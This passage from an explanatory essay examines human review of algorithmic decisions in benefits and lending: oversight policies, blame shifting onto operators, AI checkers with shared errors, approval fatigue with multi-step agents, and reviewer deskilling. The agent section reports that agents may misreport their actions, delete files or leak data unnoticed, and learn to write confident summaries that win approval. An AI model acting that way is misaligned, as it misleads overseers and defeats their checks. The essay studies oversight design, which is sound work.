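Some critics think that requiring review does damage beyond the errors reviewers make. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies ask of them, so the policies reduce scrutiny of government algorithms without reliably reducing the harm, and give agencies a false sense of security. For example, a member of parliament who worries that a benefits system treats single parents unfairly may be reassured to hear from the minister that a case handler checks every refusal, even though the system has not changed.

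Green would move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The justification would then need democratic review and approval. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment also comes before first use, but the deployer only has to describe its oversight, and nobody has to approve the assessment.

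This is a better safeguard than a signature on each refusal, particularly if the evidence includes a test with seeded errors. But an agency might prove that handlers catch most errors when they read 20 files a day, then give them 80 a day after launch, so the approval would have to lapse when the conditions change. An agency that fails the test might also drop the handlers and keep the system, which would leave applicants no better off.

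Reviewers can also be blamed when a system fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, looked at well-known accidents with automated systems and how the media covered them. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Naughton's Observer column *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car. That car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

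A credit officer who must clear 80 files a day could end up taking the blame for the system's errors. If a newspaper reports that the bank refused a loan because of late-paid invoices, the bank can say that an officer approved the refusal. A more accurate system may make this worse, because officers who rarely see an error are less prepared for one, and each error they miss looks like their own carelessness.

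A proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, did not cover many systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues say this gave companies an incentive to say a system had a human in the loop without explaining what the human did.

### Reasons to involve a person anyway

The usual reasons for review differ in how far they depend on the reviewer being right.

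| Reason | Does it depend on the reviewer's accuracy? | Does it require a check on every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing circumstances missing from the data | Yes, in the cases where they matter | Only if nobody can predict which cases those are |
| Stopping a systematic failure | Yes, but in spotting patterns | No, since the totals may reveal it sooner |
| Having someone answer for the decision | Partly, though time and power matter more | No, a manager can answer for the system |
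| Treating the person with dignity | No | No, if people can easily get a hearing |

A system can be right in 98% of cases and still be wrong about nearly everyone whose employer reports pay late. The handler may be less accurate overall but right about the warehouse worker, because the handler has the payslips. This reason for review weakens as systems improve, since an agency can let the software read the payslips too. Eventually it might apply only to information nobody has written down, such as what an applicant explains on the phone.

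Calling a system "more accurate" also requires agreement on the right answer. The Virginia judges who were lenient with young defendants were weighing blame as well as risk, and a better forecast doesn't show how much blame someone deserves. Such cases are a strong argument for human judgement, but they are less common in loan and benefit offices, where a rule often determines the answer.

A supervisor can stop the system during a systematic failure without being more accurate than it is on individual claims, or even knowing which refusals are wrong.

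When someone has to answer for a decision, the person affected has somebody to question, and the organisation has a reason to take care. Elish's cases show how this fails when the person held responsible had no real control. A bank could hold the executive who bought the system responsible for its error rate, and hold officers responsible only for files they had time to read. This would put responsibility closer to the people who set the caseload.

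Dignity is the reason for requiring human review that is least affected by better AI. Many people feel that nobody should lose their income without another person having considered their situation, however good the software is. On this view, a correct refusal can still be disrespectful if the applicant never had the chance to speak to anyone. But a refusal is hardly more respectful because an officer looked at it for thirty seconds without the applicant knowing. An applicant might also reasonably prefer a correct payment from a machine to a wrong refusal from a sympathetic official.

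### Reviewing only the cases that people contest

Giving a hearing to those who ask could serve dignity with fewer errors. The table uses the same 10,000 recommended benefit refusals, 200 of them wrong, and the same handlers, who catch 60% of wrong refusals and mistakenly override 5% of correct ones. It also keeps the fivefold weight on wrongful refusals.

| Who gets a review | Wrongful refusals left | Wrongful grants added | Total harm |
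|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Everybody | 80 | 490 | 890 |
| Half of those wrongly refused and 400 of the rest | 140 | 20 | 720 |
| 5% of those wrongly refused and 5% of the rest | 194 | About 25 | About 995 |

Review on request does best in this example if people with a good case are much more likely to ask. One in five of the refusals the handler then reviews is wrong, and the people asking may also provide new evidence. If hardly anyone asks, as Cigna expected of its patients, the result is almost the same as no review.

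The right to contest a decision therefore helps little unless people get reasons they can understand and a procedure they can manage while short of money. Even in the better version of the example, 100 people with a good case never ask for a review. An agency would need random checks to find out what happened to them. Some refusals, such as those that could leave someone homeless, may be serious enough to justify review without a request.

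### Overseers who need overseeing

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) starts from the possibility that overseers are incompetent or have harmful incentives. Democracies face a similar problem with politicians and deal with it by building distrust into their institutions, for example through elections and courts, which gives citizens better reason to trust the government. Laux applies this idea to AI oversight, proposing principles such as justification, periodic mandates and collective decisions.

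A bank could apply principles from democratic theory by requiring reviewers to give reasons, serve one-year terms and decide serious cases in pairs. These measures limit the damage when reviewers fail, so they remain useful even if training does not work. They also take staff time, and two officers under the same sales target may fail in the same way. Nobody seems to have tested these principles together on people who review AI decisions.

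In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) thinks the usual focus on one person and one machine is too narrow. Professionals develop expertise by dealing with others, so good oversight depends on relationships among the people who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people affected. AI can weaken these relationships. An officer who sees a high-confidence score may not ask a colleague, and Banks cites research in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

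Developers who talked to handlers could learn that employers often report pay late, and fix the problem for every applicant at once. But handlers can spread mistakes when they talk to each other, so they should record their own answers before they discuss a case.

### A second AI system as the checker

If human reviewers are less accurate than the system, a second AI could check it instead. The second AI wouldn't get tired and could read every file. Under the AI Act, however, it could only assist the reviewers of a high-risk system, not replace them, because they must be natural persons. The larger problem is that the two AI systems may make the same mistakes.

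*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* includes a simple formula for this problem:

chance of establishing a failure = p × (1 − s × k)

Here p is the chance that the checker catches an error if it shares nothing with the original system, s is how heavily the two draw on the same underlying model, and k is the share of AI errors they have in common. Suppose a checker would find 80% of errors if it were independent (p = 0.8), but it uses the same model as the first system (s = 1) and half of the errors are shared (k = 0.5). It then finds only 40%, so it misses 120 out of 200 errors, compared with 40 for an independent checker. The paper's values are assumptions chosen to fit legal and market conditions, not measurements, so the formula explains the problem without showing how large it is.

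Buying the checker from another company may not prevent shared errors. Vaccaro and colleagues used a second agent from a different model family to check their automated analysis, and they warn that different families can still make similar errors. Under the formula, a fixed rule should be safer for simple questions. A rule that adds up the months on the payslips shares almost nothing with a language model, so its mistakes will be different.

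People's errors tend to differ from an AI's, as in the pooled diagnoses. People may therefore also be able to check systems more accurate than they are, provided they judge the evidence before seeing the AI's answer.

### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and email. Suppose the benefits agency's agent fetches an applicant's records, writes to former employers, reads the replies, calculates the benefit and drafts the decision. If this takes 20 steps, each right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, about 18% of claims will contain at least one error. Five handlers with a combined 150 hours a week would have only nine seconds per step if they had to approve every step of 3,000 claims in that time.

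*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make effective oversight harder. Users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal, and its repeated requests for permission cause "approval fatigue", so they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Reading the final output is not enough, because an agent may have deleted a file or disclosed private data while producing a good letter. The agent's own account of what it did can also be misleading.

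Expertise offers limited protection against misplaced trust. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A handler could similarly read "contacted employer to confirm dates" and never check whether the agent had written to the right company.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that people cannot approve every action and recommends human decisions at defined points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. At the agency, looking up a record would need no approval, while sending a refusal or closing a claim would. People could review routine steps in batches. Agents that prove reliable could then be given more freedom.

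Relaxing the checks is risky if the evidence of reliability comes from the overseers' own approvals. Tired overseers approve more, which makes the agent's record look better and leads the agency to relax the checks further. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related loop in training, where an agent can learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve if developers treat approvals as a sign of success. An agency should therefore decide how much freedom to give an agent by planting errors and comparing the agent's summaries with the raw logs.

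One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but not with fatigue after hours of approvals, which they say calls for breaks, rotation and shared shifts. These proposals are sensible, but the paper does not test them on people who supervise agents.

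### Skills that reviewers lose

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to take over in the rare situations where they are needed. Mitchell and colleagues, who write that "oversight degrades the overseer," think the same is happening with AI agents.

The evidence is suggestive but weaker than that sentence implies. The clearest warning from professional work is the fall in the Polish endoscopy doctors' detection rate, which may have other causes. Much of the other evidence in the paper comes from users' own accounts and from studies of people who used AI to write or code, which is different from checking an AI's decisions. A handler who works out every claim before seeing the recommendation should lose much less skill than one who only clicks "approve".

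Training newcomers may be a bigger problem than keeping experts in practice. A senior credit officer learned to read accounts before the software arrived. Someone who starts in 2027 may never assess a loan from scratch, and in 15 years the bank could have no one who can recognise a bad recommendation. If a bank drops routine review to save money, it also removes the work that teaches its future reviewers.

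Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI. When the system is much more accurate than they are, practising on live cases exposes patients or applicants to more errors. Organisations can avoid most of these errors by having staff practise on closed cases with known outcomes, or decide live cases independently while the more accurate process determines the result. Either way, the employer pays for staff time that produces no decisions.
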